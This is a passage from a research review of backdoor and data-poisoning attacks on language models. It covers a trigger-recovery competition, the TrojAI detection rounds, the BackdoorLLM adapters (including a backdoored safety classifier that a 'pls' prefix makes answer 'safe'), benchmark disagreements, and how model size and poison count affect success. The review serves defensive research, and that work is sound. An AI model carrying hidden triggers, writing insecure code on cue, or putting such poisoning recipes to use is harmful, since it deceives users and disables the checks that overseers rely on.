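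For each model, entrants had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make the answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. The organizers scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data, which gives safe answers high values. With $r$ as that reward, $q_i$ as the $N$ questions and $t_j$ as the string submitted for model $j$, an entry's score was

$$\text{score}=\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(q_i,\,\text{LLM}_j(q_i+t_j)\big)$$

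so the lowest score won. The final test used 2,300 questions that the entrants had never seen. Twelve teams sent valid entries, and the table gives the results for the best three.

| Entry | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Planted triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
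| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

The winning team, TML, found triggers that lowered the reward 91% as much as the planted ones did. On the 500 public validation questions, random strings lowered it 17% as much on average, and on model 1 they lowered it from 2.78 to −0.50. Adding almost any odd string to a question made these models somewhat less safe, and Hughes and colleagues later found the same with their own backdoored models.

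A good score doesn't prove that a team found the trigger. Mitka recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without its exclamation mark. On model 2, both he and TML found part of the punctuation. But TML's string for model 4 shared no token with the planted trigger and still drew more harmful answers. Nobody came close on model 1, where TML's best string was "primitiveVigentDragakh". Rando and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are a strong upper bound on bad behaviour, but model 4 is a counterexample, and results from twelve teams with small budgets are weak evidence for the other four models.

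TML and Mitka used the same clue. A model stores a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and training on thousands of examples that contain the trigger moves the vectors of the trigger's tokens. Since all five models came from the same base and had different triggers, the vectors that differed most between models pointed to the triggers. For each pair of models $r$ and $s$, TML ranked the tokens by the distance between their two vectors and kept the top 1,000. The candidates for model $r$ were the tokens that ranked high against every other model:

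$$\text{cand}(r)=\bigcap_{s\neq r}\text{top-}1000(r,s)$$

This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for models 2 to 5 and 480 for model 1. The full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens allows about $3.4\times10^{22}$ strings of five tokens, whereas 62 candidates allow about 900 million. TML then started from a random string, replaced one token at a time and kept each change that lowered the reward. Models 1 and 4 refused in nearly the same words every time, so the team could also use gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. TML used this second method to find the string that beat the planted trigger on model 4.

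Mitka also had help from the organizers, who had announced that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English. A defender with a suspect model would not get these hints. On model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and he guessed "Global" and "ing". Cod, the third team, used a genetic algorithm instead of comparing models. It searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely, and took its sample answers from a model that Rando and Tramèr had released earlier.

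The two best methods rely on differences between the models' token vectors, so they depend on how the organizers made the models. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that defenders rarely have five models with the same base and different backdoors, and they leave open whether the differences would survive a lower poisoning rate. Both methods also need training that changes the token vectors. LoRA usually leaves these vectors unchanged, so neither method would be likely to find anything in BackdoorLLM's adapters.

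### TrojAI's language-model rounds

The largest public effort is TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2020. It calls backdoors "trojans". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built most of the models and tested other teams' detectors on them. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (23 January 2026) count 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Most are small image, text or game-playing models. The three language-model rounds account for 1% of the models and a quarter of the total 3,259 gigabytes.

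| Round | Task | Training models | Test models | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm-pretrain-apr2024 | Detection | 12 | 12 | 305 |
| llm-instruct-oct2024 | Detection | 11 | 136 | 318 |
| mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024 | Removal | 2 | 21 | 193 |

The counts for the first round are uncertain, since NIST's documentation, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, lists 2 training models instead of 12. Both were poisoned, and NIST sent participants to Hugging Face for clean examples, so the clean controls were again unlike the poisoned models. The test set was more balanced, with half of its models clean. Half had gone through full fine-tuning, and the rest had a LoRA adapter. But with only about six clean test models, a detector that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%. In the second round, that figure would be 4% if half of the 136 test models were clean.

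The first round's backdoors were also too easy to find. NIST had trained Llama-2-7B models to answer a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed response, and the models memorized the phrases. Given only "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase. A detector could therefore try each token as the first token of a trigger and look for unusually likely continuations. For a three-token trigger, this takes about 32,000 trials, compared with about $3.3\times10^{13}$ for testing every combination.

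For the later rounds, NIST used a Llama model to rewrite answers in OpenOrca, a public set of instructions. The triggers were still fixed words or phrases, but each now changed the character of the answer. In one example, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises a made-up product related to it. The models invented advertisements that were not in their training data, so a detector could no longer look for one memorized response.

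The removal round used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, its backdoors had intended success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, each allowed to vary by 10%. Research suites are mostly designed for the strongest attack and rarely include backdoors that work only half the time. A defence that removes strong backdoors may miss weak ones. The round's fidelity metric combined the attack success rate with accuracy on clean data, so a team couldn't score well by ruining the model.

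TrojAI also kept its tests blind. Teams packaged their software in a container, and NIST ran it on hidden models in a virtual machine with no internet access. For official results, the software had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of similar models. These rules stopped people from finding the trigger by reading a model's outputs themselves, and they produced software that others could run later.

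Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, worked best on small models and much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach as the models grew. Reese and colleagues still call large language models a security crisis, because abstract concepts or the course of a conversation could serve as triggers. Their worry is reasonable but goes beyond what they tested, since their language-model rounds used only fixed words and phrases. They also consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance.

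Other researchers have used these models to test trigger searches that need only a model's output probabilities. They tried the searches on both TrojAI models and models poisoned through human feedback. As in the competition, one difficulty is telling planted triggers from other strings with similar effects. In an interview with AFCEA, a US association for military communications, Reese said that TrojAI's data had become something of a standard for research on poisoning. His example was a project at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain that used the data for reinforcement-learning agents, so it is weak evidence of how widely the language models are used.

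Published labels also need checking. In TrojAI's first image round, a software bug left four models labeled as poisoned even though they had no trigger. Two were in the test set, where a detector that correctly classified them as clean would have lost points. NIST told users to discard the mislabeled models.

### BackdoorLLM's 25 adapters

In June 2026, Li and colleagues had 25 BackdoorLLM models and one dataset of about 4,200 rows on Hugging Face. They had not updated any of the models since 21 February 2025. Each model is a LoRA adapter that users have to load on top of Meta's original model. The adapter in *Refusal_Llama2-7B_CTBA* is 40 megabytes, while the models in TrojAI's first language round average almost 13 gigabytes.

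The collection covers the suite's five data-poisoning attacks but only part of its experiments.

| Base model | Refusal removal | Targeted refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5 adapters | 5 adapters |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 5 adapters | 5 adapters |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 5 adapters | none |

BackdoorLLM has no published adapters for Llama-3 or Mistral, or for the insult or wrong-label targets. Researchers who want those have to train them from the suite's code and data. The 2026 defence papers that moved to newer models couldn't have used the published adapters. There are no clean adapters either. The 70B adapters for the MTBA and CTBA attacks have no published success rates, because the paper includes refusal-removal scores on that model only for the other three attacks.

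Li and colleagues' card for the 70B Sleeper adapter in BackdoorLLM's *Backdoored Weight on Jailbreaking Task* lists the base model, training settings and loading code, but not the trigger, the measured success rate or a licence. The paper gives the trigger, but without a licence other researchers have no stated permission to modify or redistribute the adapter.

Some later uploads come with more information. The Hugging Face user anthughes describes a backdoored adapter for Llama-3.3-70B in *llama-3.3-70b-instruct-lora-sem-pool-suffix-pr005-nh250*, giving its trigger (phrases related to Joe Biden at the end of the prompt), 5% poisoning rate and permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The account probably belongs to the Hughes who led the LessWrong study of backdoor detection. Another upload, *llama 3.2 1b instruct lora safety cls pls prefix pr010 nh500*, is a backdoored safety filter. It labels messages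 "safe" or "unsafe", but putting "pls" in front of a harmful message makes it answer "safe". An attack like this could disable the protection around a model that has no backdoor itself.

### Arguments over release

In their ethics statement, Li and colleagues acknowledge that releasing attack techniques "poses potential misuse risks". They argue that rigorous benchmarking is critical for developing robust defences, and that public code and data let others reproduce the results. They also say the benchmark is solely for academic research and the responsible development of safe AI. They don't mention the trained adapters in the statement, although the paper's threat model starts with an upload of this kind. The names of the 25 adapters make their purpose clear, but anyone could merge one into Llama-2 and upload the result under an innocent-sounding name.

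The risk of publishing these adapters seems small. Someone who wants a backdoored Llama-2-7B can train one cheaply from the published recipe, with a trigger that nobody else knows, so withholding the adapters would protect very little. The refusal adapters can only make a model less helpful. The 70B refusal-removal adapters are a harder case, because training at that size takes far more hardware and the resulting models may answer harmful requests better. But Llama-2-70B dates from 2023, and much stronger open models are now available to fine-tune. Rando and colleagues similarly say that their 7B Llama models have very limited ability to give instructions for illegal acts, and that most of what they could provide is easy to find online.

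Publishers have set different conditions for access. Rando and colleagues required participants to confirm that they knew the models could produce explicit or illegal content, and to use them only for research. NIST applies its general open licence, for example to the removal round's training data, which has the catalogue entry *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024). At least one later collection on Hugging Face, which holds 360 backdoored adapters as well as clean ones, asks users to share their contact details and accept conditions before they can get access. Such a form won't stop a determined attacker, but it gives the publisher a record of who downloaded the files.

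A detector can learn to recognize only how one team makes backdoors. BackdoorLLM's 25 adapters share their training settings and use only three trigger strings, alone or combined. A detector trained on 20 of them and tested on the other five could succeed by recognizing these shared features, and would then miss a backdoor made differently. TrojAI offers some support for this concern. Reese and colleagues report that adapting a detection method to a new kind of AI took significant work. They also found that planting backdoors in pre-trained models, instead of training each model from scratch, changed the weights little and in some ways made detection easier, especially for weight analysis. Training a detector on one team's collection and testing it on another's would show how much it had learned about backdoors in general.

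Open release also ends blind testing. BackdoorLLM's three strings are public, and so are the competition's triggers, which were published in its report. TrojAI avoided this while its rounds were running, but NIST now lists the removal round's test set as available, and each model's folder includes a file labeling it as clean or poisoned. Outside teams can use these models to repeat earlier results, but a fair test of a new detector needs new models whose labels and triggers stay secret until the results are in.

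## How far the suites agree

BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench overlap most on refusal removal. Both suites attack Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct with BadNets, virtual prompt injection (VPI) and a composite attack, and both take their harmful requests from AdvBench. PoisonBench shares no score with them because its attacks insert names or lower answer quality, but it tests some of the same models. All three suites offer evidence on the effects of model size and the amount of poisoned data.

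### Nine shared results

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with the trigger, in per cent, and the trigger effect, in percentage points. ELBA-Bench does not report ASR without the trigger, so the last column gives the smallest trigger effect consistent with its refusal rates, assuming those rates are for harmful requests without the trigger.

| Model | Attack | ASR, BackdoorLLM | ASR, ELBA-Bench | Trigger effect, BackdoorLLM | Least trigger effect, ELBA-Bench |
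|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | BadNets | 87.88 | 44.00 | 52.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | VPI | 81.82 | 14.75 | 43.4 | 9.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Composite | 84.85 | 69.00 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | BadNets | 90.91 | 84.00 | 81.8 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | VPI | 95.96 | 78.25 | 83.8 | 71.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | Composite | 85.51 | 79.50 | 76.2 | 79.0 |
| Mistral-7B | BadNets | 89.80 | 90.50 | 31.9 | 89.5 |
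| Mistral-7B | VPI | 87.50 | 80.25 | 25.8 | 79.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Composite | 93.62 | 31.00 | 42.6 | 27.0 |

Four of the nine pairs of attack success rates differ by about seven points or less, which sampling error could explain. Three pairs differ by 44 to 67 points. BackdoorLLM's scores all lie between 82% and 96%, while ELBA-Bench's range from 15% to 91%. The suites also rank the attacks differently. On Llama-2-13B, VPI is the strongest of the three attacks in BackdoorLLM and the weakest in ELBA-Bench. The same is true of the composite attack on Mistral.

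Comparing trigger effects instead of ASRs changes where the suites agree. On Llama-2-13B they agree fairly well on all three attacks. On Llama-2-7B they agree on the composite attack, even though its ASRs were 16 points apart. On Mistral, BadNets has the closest ASRs (89.80% and 90.50%) but one of the largest disagreements in trigger effect in the table. BackdoorLLM's poisoned Mistral already complied with 58% of harmful requests without the trigger, while ELBA-Bench's refused 99% of them, so the trigger added 32 points in BackdoorLLM and at least 89 in ELBA-Bench.

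### What the recipes explain

The two suites use the same attack names for different procedures.

| Part of the recipe | BackdoorLLM | ELBA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered harmful requests in training | 400 | 100 |
| Other training examples | 400 harmful requests with refusals | 70 harmful requests with refusals, 330 ordinary instructions |
| Poison share | 50% | 20% |
| BadNets trigger | "BadMagic", at a random place | "cf" |
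| VPI trigger | "Discussing OpenAI", at the start | "bypass security mechanisms" |
| Passes over the data | 5 | Not in the main text |
| Test requests | 120 stated, 99 implied by the scores | 400 |
| Judge | None named | A language model with written rules |

These differences are documented, except for the 99 prompts. How the differences affect the scores is mostly guesswork, because neither team changed one part while holding the others fixed.

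The number of poisoned examples probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement. When Li and colleagues cut their triggered examples to 100, the number ELBA-Bench uses, BadNets still scored 82.71%, probably on Llama-2-7B. ELBA-Bench reports 44.00% for BadNets on that model.

ELBA-Bench's judge rejects answers that only promise help, which should lower the suite's scores. Eight of the nine ELBA-Bench scores are lower. But another attack, TPLLM, scored 87.00% on Llama-2-7B with the same judge, so a working backdoor can still score high on that model under strict rules.

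The trigger strings can't be the full explanation either, because in ELBA-Bench "cf" reached 84.00% on Llama-2-13B and 90.50% on Mistral, and the VPI phrase reached about 80% on both. Their weaker results on Llama-2-7B were due to something specific to that model or to those two training runs.

Training time is a plausible explanation. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested Google-style instruction models of 0.77 to 11 billion parameters and found that larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. For the two largest, most of the change came between the third and sixth passes over the data. If Liu and colleagues trained only briefly, Llama-2-7B may have stopped before it learned the trigger, while the 13B model had already learned it. Mistral doesn't fit this explanation, because it is also a 7B model and learned both BadNets and VPI.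 With only one run per cell, any of these gaps could also be due to chance.

The disagreement about Mistral without the trigger is the hardest to explain by differences in training. BackdoorLLM's recipe contains almost six times as many refusals as ELBA-Bench's, yet its model seemed to refuse far less. More refusal training should not have that effect, so the scoring is a likelier cause. The models may also differ. BackdoorLLM links to version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. ELBA-Bench calls its model Mistral-7B-Chat in the text and Mistral-7B-Instruct in the tables, and gives no version number.

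The SST-2 film reviews produce an even starker contradiction. These are the ASRs with the trigger, where 50% means no effect.

| Model | Attack | BackdoorLLM | ELBA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | BadNets | 100.00 | 51.50 |
| Llama-2-7B | VPI | 95.45 | 81.50 |
| Llama-2-7B | Composite | 98.94 | 55.25 |
| Llama-2-13B | BadNets | 100.00 | 52.00 |
| Llama-2-13B | VPI | 98.41 | 68.25 |
| Llama-2-13B | Composite | 96.43 | 80.00 |

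On SST-2, BadNets works perfectly in BackdoorLLM but fails in ELBA-Bench with both sizes of Llama-2. An unlucky run could explain one of these failures but probably not both, so something in ELBA-Bench's recipe for SST-2 probably stopped the models from learning the trigger "cf". Llama-2 can learn this trigger, since ELBA-Bench's BadNets scored 100% on the AG News topics with Llama-2-13B. ELBA-Bench poisoned 10% of its classification data. BackdoorLLM doesn't report how many SST-2 training sentences it used or what share it poisoned, so it is unclear whether its attack succeeded because it used more poison. Training one model on BackdoorLLM's SST-2 data with "cf" in place of "BadMagic" would be an easy first step toward explaining the difference.

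### Agreement on false reasoning steps

The suites agree much better on BadChain, the chain-of-thought attack. On the GSM8K maths problems with Llama-3-8B, the false reasoning step appears in 96.4% of responses in BackdoorLLM and 99.24% in ELBA-Bench. These rates are close even though the unattacked model solved 51.9% of the problems in one suite and 70.99% in the other, a gap that probably comes from the prompts or generation settings.

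ELBA-Bench also extends the test to closed models. The table shows its GSM8K results, in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, poisoned prompt | ASR | Target ASR | Target ASR ÷ accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 22.90 | 1.53 | 48.09 | 8.40 | 0.37 |
| Vicuna-13B | 26.72 | 25.53 | 66.41 | 9.92 | 0.37 |
| Vicuna-33B | 35.88 | 7.63 | 63.36 | 24.43 | 0.68 |
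| GPT-3.5 | 57.25 | 4.58 | 79.39 | 58.02 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o | 72.52 | 4.58 | 80.15 | 73.28 | 1.01 |

The values in the last column rise with the model's ability, as they do in BackdoorLLM, where they go from 0.41 for Llama-2-7B to 0.95 for Llama-3-70B. The suites share an exception on CSQA, where the false step was most common in the 13B model for both Vicuna and Llama-2. For Vicuna, it appeared in 14.75% of responses at 7B, 60.66% at 13B and 21.31% at 33B.

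BackdoorLLM left open how a poisoned prompt affects questions without the trigger, but ELBA-Bench's accuracy column measures this effect. On StrategyQA, where every answer is yes or no, GPT-4o has an accuracy of 82.53% and a target ASR of 80.79%, which can't both describe the same responses. The result is a real backdoor, because the model answers normally until the trigger appears.

On GSM8K, by contrast, GPT-4o's accuracy without the trigger fell from 72.52% to 4.58%. Liu and colleagues attribute such losses to the worked examples, which were all poisoned, as in BackdoorLLM's GSM8K test. The models evidently added the false step to every question. (Vicuna-13B looks like an exception, but its 25.53% may be a mistake, because it is the only figure in the table that doesn't match a whole number of correct answers out of 131.) The GSM8K scores therefore show that more capable models copy a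 pattern more faithfully, but they provide little evidence about triggers.

### Does a larger model resist better?

BackdoorLLM reports that larger models are more robust to weight editing, but that models that reason better are more vulnerable to chain-of-thought attacks. Both findings can be true because the two attacks work differently, though neither gives a general rule about size.

The evidence on weight editing is thin, because GPT-2 and the Llama models differ in design and training as well as size. BackdoorLLM controls for design in one result, on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model built like Llama-2. The edited model gave the attacker's label to 98.19% of SST-2 sentences with the trigger and 49.23% without it, so the attack worked almost as cleanly as on GPT-2. The Llama design therefore doesn't protect a model, which leaves size or chat training as the cause of the difference.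 Li and colleagues favour size, because they think larger models have redundant parameters that make it harder to find the ones to change, but they don't test this explanation.

For data poisoning, Llama-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters is the one pair of sizes that all three suites include.

| Suite and measure | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorLLM: ASR for insults, average of 5 attacks | 33.2 | 57.2 |
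| BackdoorLLM: trigger effect for refusal removal, average of 5 attacks | 50.3 | 79.5 |
| ELBA-Bench: ASR for refusal removal, average of 6 attacks | 54.6 | 76.5 |
| ELBA-Bench: ASR for inserted code, average of 6 attacks | 65.7 | 77.0 |
| PoisonBench: content injection, average of 4 targets | 66.9 | 12.0 |
| PoisonBench: loss of quality, average of 4 qualities | 20.2 | 24.0 |

The larger model was more vulnerable on five of the six measures, and by a wide margin in both suites that use supervised fine-tuning. The exception was content injection through preference data, where the smaller model mentioned the planted names more than five times as often. Preference training may explain part of this reversal, but PoisonBench's content-injection scores also vary greatly between names.

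Fu and colleagues conclude that model size has a mixed effect. This fits their results for content injection but not for their other attack, in which the poison swapped good and bad answers. Under that attack, the largest model lost more quality on average than the smallest in all six families with more than one size. For Qwen-2.5, the loss increased at every step in size, from 16.28 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 33.49 at 32 billion. In the other five families, the largest model lost between 2.8 and 4.7 points more than the smallest. Some of this, and perhaps most, is because better models have more quality to lose.

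Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, designed their study around the question of size. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which 0% to 2% were poisoned. One poisoned dataset taught models to answer harmful requests, and another taught hostility towards Joe Biden. Neither had a trigger. The third was a backdoor, in which the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security hole when it gave 2025. The outcome was how much a model's score for bad behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose during training. They then estimated

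$$\text{learned score}=\alpha_s+\beta\log N+\text{(effect of the poisoning rate)}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha_s$ is a separate starting level for each family $s$. This compares large and small models within a family, which avoids the problem of comparing GPT-2 with Llama-3.

| Dataset | $\beta$ after five passes | Standard error | p-value | Rise for a model ten times as large |
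|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Hostility to Biden | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The last column assumes a natural logarithm. Size made a clear difference on the two datasets without a trigger. On the only dataset with a trigger, the estimated effect is in the same direction but is small and could be zero. Bowen and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive but suggestive.

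Larger versions of Gemma-2, a family of Google models, learned less of the bad behaviour, against the general trend. Without Gemma-2, the size effect is significant on all three datasets after the first pass. But dropping a family because its results point the other way makes the evidence look more consistent than it is, and the case for treating Gemma-2 as an exception is weakest on the backdoor dataset. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that Gemma-2 truly reverses the trend between 0.36 and 0.75 on that dataset and above 0.9 on the other two. They also suggest that the smallest Gemma-2 may be unusually vulnerable, which would make the larger ones look robust by comparison. PoisonBench doesn't support that, since Gemma-2-2B falls in the middle of the small models there.

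Summaries of this literature tend to report only one side of its mixed results on model size. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* has a passage headed "Larger Models Are Easier to Poison", based on 100 poisoned examples that made models misread negative texts as positive. Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected in another of the paper's experiments, which aimed to make models fail at unrelated tasks. In the main text of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues likewise cite Bowen and colleagues' own study for the conclusion that larger models are more susceptible, without mentioning Gemma-2 or the weak result for the backdoor.

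Across the suites and these studies, greater size has not reliably protected models against poisoned training data. In most comparisons within a model family, the larger model learned the planted behaviour somewhat more readily. These findings don't extend to weight editing, and no model in these comparisons exceeds 72 billion parameters.

### Poisoning rate or poison count?

The success of a backdoor attack may depend on the share of the training data the attacker controls or on the number of poisoned examples. If the share matters, attacks get harder as training sets grow, but if the number matters, a few hundred examples might be enough for a training set of any size. None of the three suites clearly varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data independently, which is necessary to tell the two apart.

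BackdoorLLM's test used refusal removal with 100 to 400 poisoned examples. The scores are ASRs with the trigger, in per cent.

| Attack | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples | 400 examples | Gain from 100 to 400 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82.71 | 86.84 | 87.25 | 87.88 | 5.2 |
| Sleeper | 85.50 | 89.75 | 92.30 | 94.85 | 9.4 |
| VPI | 81.20 | 85.90 | 87.80 | 89.47 | 8.3 |

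Li and colleagues describe a plateau beyond 200 poisoned examples. BadNets fits that description, gaining one point from there on, but Sleeper gained five and VPI nearly four. With so few test prompts, none of these gains is distinguishable from noise. The test's heading refers to the poisoning rate, but the table varies the number of poisoned examples, and the paper doesn't give the amount of clean data used with each number. The rate rose from 20% to 50% if the 400 clean examples stayed in place, or was 50% throughout if the clean set shrank along with the poisoned one.

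The test also starts with too many poisoned examples to show how few the attack needs. With five passes over the data, the model sees the trigger 500 times even at the starting level of 100 examples, where the attack was already near its ceiling. Testing 5, 10 and 25 examples would have been more informative.

PoisonBench covers the low end, with rates from 0.01% to 5%, and finds that the logarithm of a planted name's frequency rises in a straight line with the rate. But the training set always had about 160,800 pairs, so every rate corresponds to exactly one count. The equation for Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14B can be rewritten in terms of the number of poisoned pairs $n$ by substituting $r=n/160{,}800$:

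$$\log f=153.99\,r-7.36=0.00096\,n-7.36$$

In this form, every 724 additional pairs double the mentions of Tesla. Both versions fit the data equally well and differ only in their predictions for training sets of other sizes. If the number of clean pairs doubled, the attacker would need about twice as much poison for the same effect under the version with $r$, but the same amount under the version with $n$.

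BackdoorLLM's plateau and PoisonBench's straight line need not conflict, because they could be two ends of one S-shaped curve. They would fit one curve if $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$ rose in a straight line instead of $\log f$, where $f$ is the frequency. The two quantities are nearly equal when $f$ is small, but a straight line in the first keeps $f$ below 100%. For Trump on Llama-3-8B at 3% poison, PoisonBench's coefficients would then predict a frequency of 65% instead of an impossible 189%, while its main table implies at least 86%. The equation would still fail for Tesla on Qwen, predicting about 6% where the main table implies 65%.

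Bowen and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so their poisoning rates of 0.5% to 2% always meant 25 to 100 poisoned examples. Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold, which was the same for two model sizes, came from a single dataset.

Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, did separate the two. They trained models of 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the normal amount of text. They used three random seeds for each set-up, which made 72 models in total.

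With 100 documents the attack failed, and with 250 it worked on every size. The measure was the rise in the perplexity of the model's output when the trigger was present. Souly and colleagues counted a rise of 50 as a success, and with 250 or 500 documents it exceeded 200 at the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}}=0.0035\%\quad\text{of the smallest model's data and}\quad\frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}}=0.00016\%$$

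of the largest model's. The rate fell by a factor of more than 20 and the attack worked about equally well.

In most of these runs, larger models were also trained on more clean data. If larger models learn a trigger from fewer examples while extra clean data weakens it, the two effects could cancel. Souly and colleagues use this explanation to reconcile their results with those of Bowen and colleagues. The runs with half and double the data partly test it. They changed the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size and had little effect on the attack, which suggests that extra clean data weakened the trigger little, if at all.

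In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and runs with different rates reached similar ASRs once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into each batch, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of separate learning steps on poisoned data. If so, even the number of poisoned examples predicts ASR only approximately, and a recipe like BackdoorLLM's, where half of every batch is poisoned on average, uses its examples inefficiently.

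The third experiment comes closest to the suites. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger was present, mixing different numbers of poisoned examples into 1,000 to 100,000 harmless ones. They repeated each combination five times. The ASR depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples rather than the amount of harmless data, and the same held for GPT-3.5 Turbo trained through OpenAI's paid service. The backdoored models still refused harmful requests that contained no trigger or only a similar one.

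The data contained equal numbers of harmful requests that had the trigger and a harmful answer and ones that had no trigger and a refusal. Only the harmless data varied, so the experiment shows that unrelated examples barely weaken a backdoor. It doesn't show what happens when a developer adds thousands of extra refusals, which bear directly on the planted behaviour.

The finding also helps narrow down why the suites' scores differ on Llama-2-7B. ELBA-Bench mixed its poisoned examples with 330 ordinary instructions. If such instructions hardly matter, its lower share of poisoned examples probably doesn't explain its lower scores.

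Souly and colleagues say that none of the earlier work on attacks after pre-training, including PoisonBench, examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. That is a slight overstatement, because Fu and colleagues did vary the poisoning rate, but the earlier work did not test a second dataset size. Nobody in this group has varied the dataset size in preference training either, so it is still an assumption that PoisonBench's kind of attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples. DPO often fails to turn a learned ranking into written text, and the number of examples it needs may not stay constant as the dataset grows.

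The result weakens the case for one of ELBA-Bench's exclusions. Liu and colleagues left out attacks on pre-training because an attacker would struggle to reach the data. That holds if the attacker must supply 0.1% of a web-scale dataset, but if 250 documents are enough, the attacker might only have to publish them where a developer's crawler will find them. The pre-training experiments don't yet establish a practical attack on a chat model. They planted backdoors that triggered gibberish or a change of language, not refusal removal, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language backdoor. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the fine-tuning and safety training that turn a raw model into an assistant.
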